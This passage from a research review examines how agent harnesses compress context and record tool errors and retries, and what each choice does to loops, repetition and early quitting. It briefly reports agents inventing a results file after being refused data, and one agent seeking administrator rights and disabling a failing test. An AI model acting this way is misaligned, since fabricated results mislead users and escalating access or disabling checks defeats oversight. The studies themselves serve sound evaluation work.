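| Truncation to the last 10 steps | steps 30–39 in full | 10,000 |
| Observation masking, last 10 outputs kept | reasoning and calls from steps 1–39, outputs from steps 30–39, placeholders for the other 29 outputs | about 15,000 |
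| Compaction, 21 steps at a time | a summary of steps 1–21, then steps 22–39 in full | 18,000 plus the summary |
| Context reset after step 35 | a handoff note, then steps 36–39 in full | 4,000 plus the note |

The masking and compaction rows use the settings that Lindenbauer and colleagues chose for their main experiments. Their masking rule replaces the output of step $i$ at step $t$ whenever $i < t - 10$. Their compaction rule summarizes the oldest 21 steps once 31 have accumulated and keeps the last 10 unchanged. The first summary comes after step 31 and the next after step 52, and between them the number of unsummarized steps grows from 10 to 30. A masked history still grows slowly because the reasoning and calls stay in it, so a very long run will eventually need another way to shorten the context as well.

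By step 40, truncation has removed the record of the failed installation, and the agent may well try it again. Masking removes the error message but keeps the call and anything the agent wrote about it at step 6. After compaction or a reset, the agent has a record of the failure only if the summary or the note mentions it. *CompactionRL* (2026) warns that omitting a file path, an error message or a failed command can make later actions ineffective even when the model is good at the task.

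Truncation also removes the reason for leaving the formatter alone, and that reason survives compaction or a reset only if it was written down. Masking preserves it because the agent's own reasoning stays in place. The agent loses the task itself only under a careless rule, such as deleting the oldest messages first without protecting the prompt. But a summary can also misstate the task, which leaves the model with two conflicting versions of it.

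Anthropic distinguishes compaction, which shortens the history in place so the same agent can carry on, from a reset, which clears the context window and starts a fresh agent from a structured note about the current state and the next steps.

Any of these methods can permanently destroy information if the harness keeps no other copy, and it is hard to know in advance which tokens a later step will need. The system in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps the complete log outside the context window so the agent can retrieve any part of it later. An evaluator needs both that log and the exact text the model received at each step. With only the full transcript, a reader who sees the failed installation at step 5 and a second attempt at step 41 will mistake the repetition for stubbornness, when the model could no longer see the first attempt.

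### Masking compared with summaries

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on the 500 repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 250 steps. They tested three models, two of them both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). Each cell gives the result with the full history, then with masking, then with summaries:

| Model | Solved (%) | Cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 / 15.0 / 16.0 | 1.12 / 0.55 / 0.50 |
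| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 / 24.6 / 24.8 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 / 54.8 / 53.8 | 1.29 / 0.61 / 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 / 35.6 / 36.0 | 0.41 / 0.18 / 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 / 36.4 / 31.4 | 0.56 / 0.24 / 0.25 |

Both methods roughly halved the cost in four of the five configurations. The exception was Qwen3-32B with thinking. Its median run lasted only 15 steps, and the first summary comes after 31, so that row provides almost no evidence about summaries.

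The differences in solve rate could be due to chance, except in the last row. With thinking on, masking lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's solve rate by 4 percentage points and summaries lowered it by 9, both statistically significant drops. Without thinking, the same model lost nothing. An evaluator who tested context management only with thinking off, and assumed it was also harmless with thinking on, would have underestimated the model's score by up to a fifth.

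Run length is a more direct measure of stalling. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 50 steps per run with the full history, 44 with masking and 52 with summaries. For Qwen3-Coder 480B, runs with summaries were 15% longer than with the full history and 13% longer than with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead an agent to stop. They did not test this, and Qwen3-32B doesn't fit the pattern, since masking, rather than summaries, lengthened its runs by 13%.

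They also asked the summarizer for criticism, including whether the agent was stuck or looping and what it hadn't tried. On 150 tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, the criticism didn't raise the solve rate and made the runs even longer. Suggestions of new things to try give an agent more to do, even if none of them will work.

The right masking window depends on the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues tried the 10-step window in another harness, OpenHands, performance fell drastically, and they needed a window of 58 to match summaries. They suspect this is because OpenHands keeps retries after syntax errors in the history while SWE-agent deletes them, so ten steps of an OpenHands history can contain much less useful work. They also combined the two methods, masking old outputs throughout and summarizing only after 43 further steps had built up. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder 480B, the combination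 cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

### Repeated work after compaction

A longer run isn't necessarily a stalled one, because an agent may use the extra steps well. Testing whether compaction causes repetition requires counting repeats in runs that differ only in compaction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent operates simulated apps through program calls.

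At each point where the harness had compacted the history, they restored the apps to their exact state at that moment and let the agent continue from there under two conditions. In one, it still had the raw record of its recent steps. In the other, it had the new summary and only the latest step in full. They repeated this at 590 compaction points, for 4,640 continuations of up to five actions each. An action counted against the agent if the app rejected it with an error or if it exactly repeated an earlier call. If $G$ is the number of such actions in a continuation, the harm done by a summary $s$ is

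$$\Delta G(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{summary } s] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{raw recent history}]$$

The subtraction matters because agents also make errors and repeat themselves without compaction. At the first action after compaction, the agent with the summary made about 11 more rejected calls per 100 than the agent with the raw history. It also made 3 more repeated calls per 100, a gap that widened at the second action and persisted through the fifth. This is good evidence that compaction itself causes some repetition, at least for MiniMax-M3, the model tested, in a harness adapted from the open-source agent OpenClaw.

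Some of that repetition is sensible. An agent that has lost information should look it up again, although an exact-repeat counter will record the lookup as a possible loop. Liu (2026) separated lookups from other work in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* The agent had 24 turns to complete ten interdependent jobs and could either query the state of the jobs and resources or execute a job. Liu compared keeping the full history with truncating it to a fifth of its length.

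Truncation raised GPT-5.5's lookups from 21.0 to 63.9 per run, while the number of jobs it executed stayed about the same. It completed 85% of the jobs with truncation and 80% without, a difference well within chance. Reporting only the completion rate would have hidden the extra lookups. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, truncation raised lookups from about 19 to 55, but a digest of observed facts that took up no more space than the truncated history kept them at 19.5.

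When Liu restored the deleted facts that the agent could have queried, DeepSeek's total calls fell from 72.9 to 35.8, which shows that the loss of those facts had caused most of the extra work. Restoring the facts that no query could recover, such as how often a job had already failed, barely reduced the calls but raised completion from 66% to 78%. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores where the agent can look at things again, the same truncation caused no surge in lookups.

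The digest in that experiment came from a fixed rule that copied out facts. Summaries written by a model are less dependable, and their quality depends heavily on the instructions. Min and colleagues used the $\Delta G$ score to improve those instructions. They generated three summaries at each of 12 compaction points, showed a model the best and worst summary from each point, and had it write five new versions of the prompt. They kept the version that did best on a separate set of tasks. Kimi-K2.7-Code, which was not used in this process, solved 46.1% of 168 test tasks with OpenClaw's original summary prompt and 84.5% with the new one. It solved 82.7% with its full history and 58.3% with truncation.

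So for this model, summaries were worse than truncation under one prompt and far better under another. Results also varied for MiniMax-M3. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, truncation matched OpenClaw's summaries on one set of AppWorld tasks but scored lower on another (63.7% versus 71.4%). An evaluator who reports only "we used compaction" leaves out the setting that may matter most.

Compaction can also fail without stopping the run. In one series of training runs described in *T1* (2026), the requested summary length didn't fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents then redid completed work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs reached their time limits. The software kept recording runs and rewards as usual. *T1* cautions that a rise in turns may also reflect useful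 extra work or a reward that encourages repetition, so a developer should check what the agent could still see before penalizing long runs.

### Quitting early after a summary

Repetition is only one possible effect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, collected 200 search, coding and office tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed.

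The agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models. Part of this loss comes from the strict conditions. The earliest coding histories averaged 2,300 tokens, so their summaries had to fit in about 230, and even an agent with its whole history would sometimes need a few more actions than the reference run. The scores compare models under severe compression, and an ordinary harness would probably lose less.

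In the failed runs, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary had left out something critical, and repeating work tends to use up the budget. Summaries that presented a guess as fact appeared in 57% of the failed runs that ended early and 46% of those that ran out of actions. These are correlations among failures, but they suggest that one harness setting can produce both loops and premature quits, depending on what the summarizer gets wrong.

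The effect of interrupting the agent later depended heavily on the kind of task. In search tasks, success fell from 53% with an early interruption to 35% with a late one, because everything the agent had learned was in the text. In coding tasks, success rose from 64% to 86%, because the edited files were still on disk. Chen and colleagues also gave the agent only the task and the files, with no summary. It then solved 67% of the coding tasks after an early interruption, slightly more than the 64% with a summary, and 72% after a late one, compared with 86% with a summary.

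Wrong instructions in a summary can mislead an agent even when no important information has been lost. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summary prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as facts. The summarizer therefore writes plans, which the agent later treats as established. In one AppWorld task, a user wanted to send a friend a list of movies that fit the friend's request. The summary reduced this to sending the list, and the agent sent every title it had found.

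Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. In 15 runs, the entry was a restatement of the task that changed its meaning. Language models did the tracing by following a written procedure, and the 35 runs came from only ten task scenarios, so the proportion could differ in other scenarios. Deleting the entries that had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success on AppWorld from 76.8% to 82.1%, which supports the diagnosis. The model solved 84.1% with its full history.

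In the same experiments, that model took 12.1 steps per task with the full history, 18.6 with summaries and 30.0 with truncation. But compaction doesn't always lengthen runs. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, MiniMax-M3 took 12.8 steps with summaries and 13.4 without, and solved about as many tasks either way.

Agents may run longer with summaries partly because they fail to notice that they have finished. Min and colleagues took AppWorld runs with at least one compaction and resampled the model's last decision ten times under each kind of context. With room for 2,000 tokens, the model ended the run in 45% of samples with a summary, 77% with a truncated history and 67% with the full history. The truncated history shows the final actions and their results in order, whereas a summary turns them into a description of progress. This fits the longer runs that Lindenbauer and colleagues saw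 with summaries, though their tasks and models were different.

### Loops and the burden of memory

Compaction can cause repetition, but it can also stop loops, because a summary removes the copies of the same call that a loop adds to the history. The earlier experiments by Gumaan suggest that a failed call in the context can itself prompt another.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked at what happens before a loop begins. They measured action entropy, which describes how spread out the model's choices are:

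$$H_t = -\sum_a p_t(a) \log_2 p_t(a)$$

Here $p_t(a)$ is the probability the model gives to action $a$ at step $t$. The entropy is 1 bit when two actions are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits when one of them has a 99% probability. Nobody can list every command a model might write, so Duan and colleagues estimated the entropy from the probabilities of the tokens it did write.

Entropy drifted downward for tens to hundreds of steps before the agent began to repeat itself. A harness can therefore use a standard statistical test to check whether recent entropy tends to be lower than in runs that didn't loop and, if so, intervene before the loop starts. This requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

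Duan and colleagues tried two interventions. One summarized the history, and the other, adaptive temperature, changed how randomly the model picks its next token. The figures are the share of runs with a loop:

| Model | No intervention | Summarization | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 24.5% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 9.6% | 8.2% |

Adaptive temperature prevented more loops, but Duan and colleagues prefer summarization for strong models because it better preserved those models' accuracy. A more random agent may escape a loop by doing something useless. The reductions were small, and most loops remained. If each rate came from 500 separate runs, for example, a difference of 2.2 points would be smaller than its standard error of about 2.8.

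An agent can also suffer from a long history without looping at all. *TIDE*, whose Loop Ratio appeared earlier, measures this separately with a Memory Index:

$$MI = AUV_{\text{with history}} - AUV_{\text{without history}}$$

AUV is the share of tasks solved by each step, averaged over all steps up to the limit, so it rises when an agent solves more tasks or solves them sooner. Without history, the agent sees only the task and the current state. The index was negative for several models on FrozenLake, the grid-crossing game, where the current state shows everything the agent needs. It was positive in online shopping, where the agent has to remember what earlier pages contained.

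Phi-4-reasoning's results on FrozenLake show why the two measures need to be separate. The model looped in only 1.4% of its actions, yet it did worse with its history than without it, a problem that an evaluator looking only for loops would have missed. *TIDE* also varied how many recent turns the agent could see, and nearly all the benefit came from the five most recent. It tested short puzzles and web tasks, so a coding agent that makes an important discovery at step 12 may need to see far more turns.

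### Context anxiety

The problems in the experiments so far came from context the harness had removed, but an agent can also cut its work short because it expects to run out of room. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work prematurely as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behavior that engineers call "context anxiety".

A model may misjudge how many tokens it has left. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated this number. If a model quits early because of such an underestimate, the run's log ends with a submission and plenty of unused budget, like any other premature quit.

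In Anthropic's tests, compaction freed up space but was not enough for long tasks. Anthropic attributes this to the same agent continuing on a shortened history instead of starting fresh. The model may still be able to infer from a summary that it is deep into a long session. Context resets did work. In Anthropic's harness, one agent turned the specification into a list of tasks, and then a series of fresh sessions worked through the list one feature at a time, each starting from the notes and files that the previous one had left. This made the harness more complicated, used more tokens, added delay, and made each session depend on those notes being complete.

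When Anthropic ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the early stopping largely disappeared. The resets had become "dead weight", and a later harness replaced them with one continuous session that used automatic compaction. The early stopping therefore depended on both a model with this tendency and a context window that seemed to be filling up.

Anthropic published no rates for any of this, so the size of the effect is unknown. An evaluator can check for it by plotting premature quits against the share of the context window in use when each run ended. If quits cluster near a particular share, that suggests the window is contributing to them. The evaluator can then run the same tasks with a larger window, or with context resets, and see whether the cluster moves or disappears.

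### The Claude Code faults of March and April 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, complained in the spring of 2026 that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

| Introduced | Change | Undone | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
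| March 26 | earlier reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a bug | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| April 16 | instruction to write less | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

None of these changes affected the model weights or the API that other developers use. The episode is therefore close to a natural experiment in which the harness changed and the model stayed the same. It is an imperfect one because the changes overlapped and reached different users at different times, and the last arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7.

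With the March 26 change, Claude Code was supposed to delete older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, it deleted even the reasoning behind the current work.

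This is nearly the reverse of observation masking, which keeps the reasoning and deletes the tool outputs. Claude could still see what it had done, but less and less of its reasoning. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic didn't measure how often agents repeated themselves, so the evidence is those reports and the bug that explains them. Still, anyone who counted repeated calls in the affected sessions would have been measuring a fault in the harness.

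Code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so tests that run without pausing don't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic released the other two changes for different reasons. Internal tests had shown that medium effort made the models slightly less capable and much faster, and Anthropic judged this a good trade until users disagreed. The other change was an instruction to write less, which limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. It passed several weeks of testing because the chosen evaluations showed no loss. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt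 one at a time, and found that the instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the same build as the public. Outside evaluators can at least record the harness version and reasoning setting with every result. To catch a bug like the March 26 one, a test would also have to pause a session for more than an hour, resume it, and compare the text the model receives with the text the harness should have sent.

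## Reporting tool errors and allowing retries

When a tool call fails, most harnesses add the call and its error message to the history and let the model choose again, on the assumption that reading the error makes it less likely to repeat the call. This holds on average for larger models but not for some very small ones. Even for larger models, the next action depends heavily on where in the conversation the harness puts the error.

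### Corrective gain

Gumaan tested the assumption by comparing how likely a model is to write a particular failed call before the attempt and after the harness has recorded the failure. If $a$ is the failed call, $o$ its error message, $C$ the history before the attempt and $\pi$ the model's probability, the corrective gain is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

The gain is positive when the record made the failed call less likely, as the harness builder intended, and negative when it made the call more likely.

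The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also scored the call after a neutral reply $n$, which acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked:

$$\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, n)) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{message}} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, n))$$

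The two effects add up to $-G$. Suppose a model would write the failed call with probability 2% before the attempt, 30% after a neutral reply and 20% after the real error. Then $\Delta_{\text{copy}} = \ln(0.30/0.02) = 2.71$, $\Delta_{\text{message}} = \ln(0.20/0.30) = -0.41$, and $G = -2.30$. The model responds to the error message, which cuts the probability by a third compared with the neutral reply, but it is still ten times as likely to make the call as it was before the attempt.

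Gumaan tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools for things like files, contacts and messages. Each failing call was a correct call with one deliberate mistake, such as a misspelled tool name, so every model faced the same errors. The gain was negative for all six models, averaging −17.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) per call, or about −1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token by 2.8. The copied text accounted for 83% of the effect. The failure message added the rest, possibly because it repeated the names of the tool and the argument.

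Three of the models also repaired faulty Python functions and saw real interpreter errors. The gain per token was about the same. Here the error message did push the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the copying effect was far larger.

A negative gain doesn't always lead to a repeated call. The average repeat rate of 19% under greedy decoding comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated 27–43% of the failed calls. The other three models repeated 0–3%. Llama-3.2-1B had a gain of −12.4 nats but never repeated a call, because a call that starts out extremely unlikely can become much more likely and still not be the model's first choice.

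### Rewording the error

If the copied text does most of the damage, rewriting the error message should change little. Gumaan checked this on two of the models by recording the same failures in different ways. The table shows how each version changed the log-probability of repeating the call, compared with the standard record:

| What the harness records | Change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Error shortened to a category name | −0.28 |
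| Error expanded with correct usage and a hint | −0.20 |
| Standard record plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Error message that quotes the failed call | +0.71 |
| The same call failing twice | +3.33 |
| The same call failing three times | +4.03 |
| Description of the failure without the call | −16.37 |
| Bare note that an attempt failed | −18.62 |

The first three changes could easily be due to chance. Even a message that named the argument the model should have used had no measurable effect. Quoting the call a second time, as a Python traceback does with the line that failed, made repetition more likely, though nearly all of the increase came from SmolLM2-135M. A bare note worked at least as well as a description, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, and the description's wording mattered little.

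Other experiments have found that the content of an error message does matter. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reviews work by Ray and Goyal in which feedback that listed the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50. It also reviews a study of agents that write database queries, in which raw database errors worked about as well as more detailed feedback. These results are compatible with Gumaan's, which concern only how strongly a model tends to repeat the failed call. A list of alternatives also gives the model something else to write.

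### Free runs with one small model

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model of half a billion parameters, choose its own calls on 24 office tasks. Each run had at most six steps and used greedy decoding. A run counted as ending in a loop if it used up its steps and had repeated an action.

| Treatment of a failed call | Runs ending in a loop | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
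|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 7 (29%) | 31% | 10 |
| Standard record plus "do not repeat" | 4 (17%) | 24% | 14 |
| Failed attempt deleted | 16 (67%) | 80% | 8 |
| Failure described without quoting the call | 2 (8%) | 16% | 8 |
| Exact string blocked | 3 (12%) | 8% | 10 |
| Described and blocked | 1 (4%) | 7% | 8 |

Deleting the failed attempt from the history more than doubled the number of loops. The model then sees the same text it saw before its mistake, and under greedy decoding it writes the same call again. With blocking, the harness leaves the history unchanged and prevents the model from completing any string that has already failed.

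Neither describing the failure nor blocking the string raised task success. Gumaan writes in one passage that describing the failure did, but the results table shows success falling from 10 tasks to 8, a drop small enough to be chance. The "do not repeat" instruction, by contrast, raised success by four tasks, more than chance would easily explain, but did not clearly reduce repetition. Gumaan doesn't know why. The instruction may have made the model more careful in general.

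One run shows how blocking can stop repetition without helping the agent. The model tried to save a converted distance with `content=str(54.6806)`, which the tool rejected, and under the standard record it sent the same call five times. With that string blocked, it kept the bad argument and put pieces of the error message in an extra argument. An exact-repeat counter would no longer detect a loop, although the agent was just as stuck. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote ordinary prose where the harness needed a tool call, and no way of recording errors fixes that.

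The loops therefore hid little or none of this model's ability. That conclusion is based on 24 short tasks and one very weak model. Greedy decoding also exaggerates the harm from deleting a failure, because with random sampling the model might write a different call the second time.

### Larger models

Within each model family, the larger model showed less of the backfiring effect. In a line fitted to Gumaan's six models, the effect reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on this estimate.

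Woo and colleagues measured corrective gain on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and got the opposite sign. The gain per token averaged +0.45 for the smaller models and +0.52 for the larger ones, so recording a failure usually discouraged the model from repeating the call. In about 12% of cases, it made a repeat more likely. The two studies used different tools and errors as well as different models, so they don't show at what size the sign changes.

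Avoiding the failed call isn't always right, however. If a server is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the call exactly. If the error names a bad argument, the agent should correct it, and if the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Woo and colleagues gave models all three kinds of error and recorded the next action. They either left the error in the tool result or deleted the failed exchange and added a note about it to the user's message. Each version came with or without a sentence of guidance, for example that a retry should succeed. The figures are percentages of correct next actions, from 60 conversations each:

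| Model and error | Tool result | Tool result with guidance | Note | Note with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixable | 2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, permanent | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixable | 98 | 93 | 92 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permanent | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, temporary | 32 | 55 | 92 | 100 |
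| Qwen3-32B, fixable | 23 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Qwen3-32B, permanent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first column suggests that, whatever the cause of the error, Qwen3-8B nearly always stopped and Llama-3.1-8B nearly always called the tool again. A test of either tendency therefore needs both temporary and permanent faults. An evaluator who used only temporary faults would conclude that Qwen3-8B quits too easily, and one who used only permanent faults would conclude that Llama-3.1-8B gets stuck in loops.

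Moving the error into a note completely changed Qwen3-8B's behavior on temporary faults, even without guidance. The columns with guidance reveal less about the model's own judgment, because the harness specifies what to do.

When Woo and colleagues reported a permanent error to Llama-3.1-8B in a note and added "Do not call any tool again", the model stopped in 0 of 60 conversations. It stopped in 59 of 60 when they kept the failed exchange and put a new user message after it, and in 58 of 60 when it could see three of its own failures. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors with the ordinary record, but after only 2% when a note replaced the failed exchange. Here, as in Gumaan's free runs, deleting the evidence of a failure led the agent to make calls it would not otherwise have made.

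Keeping the exchange and adding the note in a new user turn worked best overall, though not for every model. Woo and colleagues built this approach into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool faults. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the pass rate under temporary faults rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. The approach had no measurable effect on a second benchmark. The software had to infer the type of error from the error's text, and it gave the right guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's visible errors.

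They also gave a coding agent tasks that needed data from a server that refused access. With the ordinary record, Qwen3-8B made an average of 7.7 requests per run, and in a third of its runs it wrote a results file that could only have been invented. Qwen3-32B made an average of 3.8 requests and wrote such a file in half of its runs. With the added note, both models made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. There were only six tasks per model, but the difference is large.

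Stronger models also persist after errors that they can't fix. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight frontier models tasks with obstacles such as a read-only source folder. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent saw enough evidence to know that it needed help, yet a third of the runs still continued until the budget ran out. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept retrying the write, tried to gain administrator rights and then disabled the failing test. Most counts of exact repeats would miss much of this persistence because the agent keeps changing its commands. Giving agents a tool to ask a human for help reduced the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

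Larger models still repeat calls exactly. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, planning one step at a time, repeated an identical call at least once in 30–45% of tasks on two sets of questions, often after a failed or empty result. With a longer planning horizon, the rates were 1.9% and 5.9%. Such repetition is compatible with a positive corrective gain, since a call can become less likely after it fails and still be the most likely next call.

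*SciAgentGym* (2026) analyzes 6,617 errors by agents using scientific tools and attributes loops in weaker models to their inability to interpret feedback. Gumaan's split is a reason for caution, because a model may respond to the feedback and still repeat the call due to the influence of the copied text. Telling these explanations apart requires changing what the harness records.

### Why attempts in one history are not independent

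If an agent has probability $p$ of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding within $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would reach about 94% with three attempts. But when the agent retries in the same conversation, the second attempt starts with a record of the first failure, so the attempts may not be independent.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, built a model of this situation. An attempt is a chain of $T$ tool calls, all of which must succeed. Each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in the first attempt and with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ in every later one, because the failed attempt is still in the history. The chance that an attempt succeeds is therefore $p_0=(1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ at first and $p_1=(1-\varepsilon_1)^T$ afterwards, and

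$$P(\text{success within } K) = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

If a task takes ten calls and each call fails 5% of the time, the first attempt succeeds about 60% of the time. If the failure rate per call then rises to 11%, each later attempt succeeds about 31% of the time, and the chance of success within three attempts is 81%, instead of 94% if the rate had stayed at 5%. The modest change per call has a large effect because it applies to all ten calls.

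Yang fitted the model to a coding agent called Verdent, which solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang matched the 81.2% figure with $p_1=0.113$, but this is weak evidence for the model because one free parameter can always match one number. The reported sevenfold rise in the error rate per call also depends on assuming eight calls per attempt.

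Differences in task difficulty could explain the same result. Suppose an agent always solves 73% of the tasks and has an 11% chance on each attempt at the others. It would solve about 76% of the tasks at the first attempt and 81% within three, even if its attempts were independent. In Yang's other data, two agents that started afresh each time solved 49.5% and 44.1% of tasks within five attempts, while the simple formula predicts 86.7% and 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps, which are larger than Verdent's gap, to task difficulty.

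An evaluator can separate the two explanations by retrying each task whose first attempt failed, several times with the failed history and several times without it. Because both groups contain the same tasks, any difference in success beyond chance comes from the history.

### When a clean retry helps

Yang concludes that a harness should always clear the context before retrying. This follows from the model's assumptions that a failed history raises the error rate and that clean attempts vary independently. The second assumption failed in Gumaan's free runs, where decoding was greedy and nothing was changed between attempts, so the clean attempt repeated the previous one.

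A clean retry can help if something differs the second time, such as the sampled tokens, the plan or the state of a server. It is more promising when the first attempt failed by chance and taught the agent little. If the error message contains the solution, such as the name of a missing argument, a clean retry is a poor choice unless the harness passes that information on. Some harnesses do this by having the model write a short reflection on its failure. The harness also has to restore the files, or the new attempt will start from edits that the agent doesn't remember making.

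Something must also decide that an attempt failed. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) analyzes a harness that checks each step and retries when the check fails. If a step succeeds with probability $p$, the checker is right with probability $\alpha$ and attempts are independent, then with ever more retries the chance of a truly successful step approaches

$$\frac{p\alpha}{p\alpha+(1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

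If a step succeeds 85% of the time, retrying it when a checker rejects the result can raise the success rate to 98%, provided the checker is right 90% of the time. A checker that guesses at random leaves the rate at 85%, however many retries the harness allows. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. If the checker is the benchmark's own hidden test, the result is the best of several attempts and should not appear beside single-attempt scores.

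A retry also can't give a model an ability it lacks. *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models on ten software repairs. After a badly formed code patch, the harness allowed one retry, with the rejected patch and the reason for its rejection copied into the prompt. This did not enable the models to do more than they already could. Copying the rejected patch may itself have encouraged repetition, but the experiment did not test retries without it.

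### Retries after timeouts

A timeout is a natural case for a retry, because the attempt may have been slow for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Size*, gave three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters short office-style tasks, such as extracting information or following a procedure. One harness sent only the task. Another had the model plan, answer and check its answer, and allowed up to two retries after a timeout or a failed check. On the 21 tasks that needed no web search, the numbers solved were:

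| Model | Task only | Plan, check and retry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 E2B | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 20 | 18 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 9 | 16 |

Three of Gemma's extra successes were on tasks that had timed out after 300 seconds in the simpler harness, and Cho credits the retries for them. But when Cho removed only the retries, the number of successes fell from 20 to 19 out of 24, so planning or ordinary variation in speed could explain much of the improvement on those three tasks. Retries also give a slow model more total time, so a fair comparison would include a single attempt with the same total time limit.

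None of Qwen's five imperfect answers on the 24 tasks triggered a retry, because the checker wrongly accepted them all. The planning step or chance is therefore a more likely cause of Qwen's lower score than the checks and retries, which Cho blames. LLaMA solved 17 tasks when they were simply wrapped in tags, with no retries, and 16 with the full procedure. One run per task is too few to distinguish small effects from chance.

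### How retry limits hide and create stalls

When a tool fails twice and works the third time, a harness that retries the call itself may log only one successful step. If the harness instead returns each error to the model, one agent may make three identical calls and another may quit after the first error. Automatic retries therefore hide both the repetition and the premature quit, so the two agents look the same.

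Automatic retries by the harness are useful when an evaluator wants to keep unreliable infrastructure from affecting a capability test, but they defeat the purpose of testing how agents handle errors. To pass a ToolMaze task with a temporary fault, the model itself has to call the failed tool at least twice. Woo and colleagues couldn't use the benchmark to evaluate automatic retries, because an agent would fail if its harness resolved the fault by retrying the call.

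Automatic retries are also dangerous for actions such as payments. A call that times out may still have gone through, so retrying it could repeat the action. The harness should retry such calls only if the tool recognizes duplicates or the harness has checked whether the first call went through.

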